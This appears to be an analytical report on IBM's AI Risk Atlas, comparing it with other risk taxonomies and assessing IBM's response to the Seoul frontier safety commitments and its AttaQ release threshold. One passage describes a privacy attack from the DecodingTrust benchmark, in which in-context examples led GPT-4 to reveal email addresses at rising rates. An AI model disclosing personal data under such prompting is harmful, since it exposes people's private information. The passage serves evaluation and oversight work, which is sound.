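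The first criticism of the Atlas is that it organises risks by stage of the AI lifecycle. This suits developers, but regulators tend to organise by type of harm, so matching the Atlas to a law takes extra work. For example, a company checking its duties on discrimination has to collect five fairness entries: one from training data, two from output and two from the agentic list.

That is only a small inconvenience, because the dimension labels identify the five entries. Eticas's own results also suggest that the Atlas is fairly easy to match despite its lifecycle order. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their eight public categories with 18 laws, standards and taxonomies, and IBM's Atlas was the only one with a close or exact match in all eight. MIT's repository had no match for governance or agents. The test was lenient, since one matching subcategory was enough, and it compared the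 Atlas with another taxonomy instead of a law.

The second complaint is that IBM's emphasis on automated detection gives too little weight to governance and human judgement. Eticas has found in its audits that many real failures start with problems in these areas. For example, a biased system may go live because no one in the company was required to check it for fairness first.

This is an unfair description of the catalogue. In Bagehorn and colleagues' July 2025 list, 13 of the 95 entries belong to governance dimensions, seven of them non-technical and six agentic. "Lack of testing diversity", for instance, means that a company may miss risks if its testers all come from similar disciplines. Bagehorn and colleagues also expect companies to reduce risks through software, human oversight or both. Many of the toolkit's recommended actions are tasks for people, and in watsonx.governance a use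 case cannot proceed until its risk owners have dealt with every risk.

The complaint fits IBM's tools better. The test engine measures none of the governance risks, and most of IBM's published experiments concern language models that fill in forms or pick risks. An entry about poor oversight does not specify who should be responsible for oversight. IBM has published much less about whether its human reviews work than about its automation.

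Galdon Clavell and colleagues also argue that IBM stops at detection and does not produce graded findings. Their example is a privacy test on an early version of GPT-4, using results from the public benchmark DecodingTrust. The testers put email addresses into the model's context and tried to make it reveal them. The disclosure rate was zero when they simply asked, 51% after one example of a model giving away an address, and 84% after three examples. Eticas converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5. The worst result determines the grade, which is an E, the lowest.

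The Eticas grade is more informative than the percentile ranks in IBM's test engine, because it would be bad even if every other model were worse. Using the worst result also makes sense, because an average would hide how easily the model's defences failed. But the thresholds are a first attempt, and Eticas keeps most of its other thresholds private. It has published only 32 of its 70 subcategories, while the whole Atlas is public.

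They also criticise the MIT repository, and taxonomies in general, for listing causes, harms and organisational failings together. Their examples are dataset bias, discriminatory outcomes and a lack of team diversity. The criticism applies to the Atlas too, which has close equivalents of all three in "Data bias", "Decision bias" and "Lack of testing diversity". A company that ticks all three may be counting the same problem three times.

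### Taxonomies that software can read

Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that no single taxonomy suits every purpose. Companies that use several need software that can connect them. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, explain why this matters under the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage and document risks. Providers have to store, search and share a lot of information while both their systems and the law change. Amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026.

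A machine-readable taxonomy gives each risk a permanent identifier and records in a standard form how it relates to other things. If a legal duty changes, a company can then search for every system with a risk linked to that duty, instead of rereading its files. Golpayegani and colleagues count IBM's and Eticas's taxonomies as machine-readable but not MIT's, which comes as spreadsheets. The spreadsheets do not express in a standard form how one risk relates to another. IBM's toolkit partly makes up for this by adding its own identifiers and links to MIT's labels.

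Golpayegani and colleagues also have a stake in this, because they created the AI Risk Ontology, a formal model of AI uses and their risks that IBM's toolkit builds on. Their argument for a standard format is still sound, but a standard format doesn't correct a wrong label. For example, a search for Atlas entries with MIT's "pre-deployment" label would miss "Impact on the environment", even though training a large model can use a great deal of energy and water before anyone deploys it.

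## What part does the Atlas play in IBM's Seoul safety commitments?

The Atlas lists risks but does not set limits beyond which a model is too dangerous to release. IBM promised to set such limits when it and 15 other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK and South Korean governments secured the agreement. The other companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai.

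The commitments are voluntary and contain eight numbered promises, summarised here from an unofficial copy of the text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024):

| Number | Each company promises to |
|---|---|
| I | Assess risks across the AI lifecycle, including before deployment |
| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated, and check whether a model has crossed them |
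| III | Explain how mitigations will keep risks within the thresholds |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources |
| VII | Report publicly on its progress, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders, such as governments and academics, take part in assessing risks |

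A threshold is a stated level of risk at which a developer must act. Companies can base it on what a model can do, an estimate of risk or where people will use the model, but it should be possible to check whether a model has crossed it. The companies promised to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give examples of intolerable risk. If mitigations cannot keep the risk below a threshold, the company must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) also highlights this clause. Each company was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

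### IBM's answer

IBM responded on 7 February 2025, shortly before the deadline. *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) describes how IBM's governance "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". It mentions organisational structures, human oversight and technology that together cover every phase of an AI system's life. Much of the statement lists open-source work and partnerships, such as the AI Alliance, which IBM founded with Meta, and the Granite Guardian detectors, which IBM misnames "Granite Guardium". IBM does not name a severe risk, set a threshold or describe conditions for stopping work on a model.

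IBM does not name the Atlas in the statement either. It refers readers to the October 2024 guide for Granite, its family of language models, and says the guide covers "risk mitigation taxonomies, tools and resources".

IBM's *Responsible Use Guide* calls the Atlas one of four "cornerstones" of the company's approach to safety and ethics. The February statement contains almost the same sentence but lists only the other three cornerstones, and IBM gives no reason for the change. A short section of the guide also recommends the Atlas to corporate decision makers. Later, IBM says that Granite Guardian checks for many of the harms in the Atlas.

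But IBM used a different list to train Granite. Its researchers collected example prompts and replies under seven headings, including malicious use, information hazards and human-chatbot interactions. They used software to generate more examples from these and trained the models on the results. IBM based the seven headings on its own research and on taxonomies from MIT, the industry group MLCommons and others.

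The Atlas influenced the detectors more directly. IBM's technical paper *Granite Guardian* (2024) says the Atlas informed their development. It also says the Atlas guides IBM's "broader outlook" on safety and governance, but an outlook is much vaguer than the procedures IBM promised in Seoul.

### From assessing risks to stopping a release

IBM's strongest answer is on assessing risks across the lifecycle. The guide has four steps: data preparation, training and alignment, evaluation, and continuous feedback. Staff review each data set for legal and governance issues before adding it to the training collection. They test unfinished versions of a model during training and run fuller tests afterwards, covering harmfulness, robustness and privacy. Red teams then attack the model to find weaknesses that the benchmarks missed.

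The Atlas can serve as a checklist for this work, but it has little detail on the severe risks that the Seoul commitments focus on.

Neither the February statement nor the guide contains a threshold. The Atlas could not provide one, because its entries have no measure of severity, and IBM's test engine only ranks models against each other. However, IBM does state a threshold in its answers to a transparency index run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). A Granite model must average at least 0.8 on a test called AttaQ, according to CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, published in December 2025. If a model scores lower, IBM holds its release until it can make the model safer.

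AttaQ is IBM's set of 1,402 hostile questions in seven classes: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. A higher score means safer replies. Granite 3.0 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, scored between 0.81 (personal information) and 0.87 (deception). Its average was about 0.85, so it passed.

This rule has a number, a test and a consequence, and anyone can download the questions and repeat the test. But it is not the kind of threshold IBM promised in Seoul, because AttaQ measures how safely a model replies rather than what it is capable of. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen could get the same score as one that doesn't know how. Only the first is dangerous if someone removes its refusals, and people can try this with Granite because IBM lets them download and retrain it.

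The average is also a weak safeguard. A model that scored 0.95 in six classes and 0 on violence would average 0.81 and pass. A rule based on the worst result, like the one Eticas uses in its audits, would fail the model. IBM does not explain in its answer why it chose 0.8, or describe a situation in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

The Atlas plays no visible part in the rule. When Stanford CRFM asked which risks IBM considers when developing Granite, IBM listed the seven AttaQ classes. The threshold therefore leaves out most of the Atlas, including hallucination and all agent-related risks.

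IBM says it addresses all seven harms through fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples. It does not measure the risks before fine-tuning, because the model does not yet follow instructions and the standard tests do not suit it. That is a fair technical reason, but it means outsiders cannot tell how much the fine-tuning helped. IBM's own staff recommend that watsonx.governance customers compare the risk before and after controls.

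IBM's rule for stopping is also narrower than the Seoul promise. Its answer covers only the release of a model, with no point at which IBM would stop training and no plan for a model it cannot make safe enough. The closest thing to a halt based on the Atlas is the risk owners' sign-off in watsonx.governance, where each company judges its own project and no fixed level of risk would force it to stop.

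### Accountability and openness

IBM has more evidence of keeping its other promises, though little of it involves the Atlas. Its AI Ethics Board reviews Granite models before release and gives the developers feedback. IBM does not tell Stanford CRFM whether the board can block a release. About 26% of the Granite team works under a director of model safety.

The company also does well on public reporting. Granite scored 95% in Stanford's index, the highest mark so far and 23 percentage points ahead of the next model, according to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*. The score is good evidence that IBM is open about Granite, but weak evidence about whether it controls severe risks, because the index rewards companies for disclosing what they do, even if they disclose that they do nothing. For example, IBM earned a point for saying that it does not work with any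 government or AI safety institute to evaluate Granite after development, and another for saying that it has no way of detecting text that Granite has written.

IBM paid two private security firms, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, to attack selected Granite models before release. The firms report their results to IBM. IBM has also set up a programme with the security company HackerOne that pays outsiders for finding ways to make Granite misbehave. The programme offers up to $100,000 in total, according to IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne*.

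### Has IBM published a safety framework?

METR, a non-profit organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI models, lists what companies have published since Seoul in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, where IBM appears separately from the companies with frameworks. According to METR, IBM has summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated in December 2025, counts twelve companies with frontier safety policies, and IBM is not one of them.

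METR's criteria for listing a policy are not very strict. Only nine of the twelve policies contain thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and only nine include conditions for halting deployment. METR lists the policy from Cohere, another Seoul signatory, although it has neither. IBM could probably have joined the list with a fairly short document on severe risks, even one without a complete set of thresholds.

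IBM's best defence, which its February statement does not make, is that the Seoul commitments apply only to "frontier AI". AGORA's copy defines this as general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models. Granite 3.0 8B almost certainly does not qualify. IBM estimates that the model cost about $10 million to build, and describes Granite as a family of small models for "lower-risk applications and tasks". If IBM had no frontier model in February 2025, most of the commitments did not apply to any of its models.

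That is a good reason not to expect elaborate weapons tests for Granite, but a weaker one for not publishing a framework, because the promise to publish one has no exception for companies with smaller models. IBM could have said that Granite fell outside the definition and explained which abilities would bring a later model within it. Instead, it presented its ordinary governance as consistent with the commitments.

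IBM's stated case has three parts. The first is that it supplies AI to governments and companies in fields such as finance, telecommunications and healthcare, so it deals with organisations more than with the general public. Its terms for watsonx also forbid customers from using models to conduct mass surveillance or create malware. But IBM offers Granite for free download under a licence that does not restrict how people use it. Granite has had millions of downloads, and IBM told Stanford CRFM that it has no data on how outsiders use the models.

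IBM also argues that it governs AI throughout its lifecycle. The guide supports this claim, at least for everyday harms such as toxic replies and leaks of personal data.

The last argument, that open models allow more people to find and fix faults, has some merit, and the HackerOne programme gives people a reason to look. However, IBM cannot recall a model once people have copied it. A developer that releases its models openly therefore has a greater need for a threshold before release than a developer that can switch off access later.

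### Outside scores and the EU code

The Seoul text also repeats many of the pledges IBM made to the White House in 2023, such as red-teaming and protecting unreleased models from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on those earlier pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using 30 yes-or-no questions and counting only what each company had made public by the end of 2024. IBM scored 53.3%, equal to the average, and ranked seventh. No company outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI, scored higher.

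IBM and ten other companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of protections, though IBM may have had some it did not describe. IBM has since told Stanford that it keeps unreleased Granite models under access controls. The study does not cover thresholds for severe risks, so it does not show whether IBM kept its main Seoul promise.

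The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, tested that promise across all 16 original signatories and found in February 2025 that ten had failed to fulfil every part of it publicly. Six received an F, and the best grade was a B-, for Anthropic. The announcement does not give IBM's grade. Even the companies with published policies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had vague thresholds.

IBM made a further commitment in August 2025 by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that IBM was among the first 26 companies to sign. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to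 the few with the most advanced models.

That last chapter probably does not apply to Granite. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. IBM estimates that Granite 3.0 8B took 5.66 × 10^23, about one-eighteenth of that threshold.

The signature could still matter if IBM builds a model with systemic risk. The code would then require the company to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. This requirement, which METR quotes in its comparison of safety policies, is more specific than anything in IBM's February statement. To meet it, IBM would need tests of dangerous capabilities, which the Atlas does not provide.

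Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee safety either. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, reported that the largest of them had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But outsiders can notice a company weakening a threshold only if it has published one, and the only number they could watch for IBM is the 0.8 on AttaQ.
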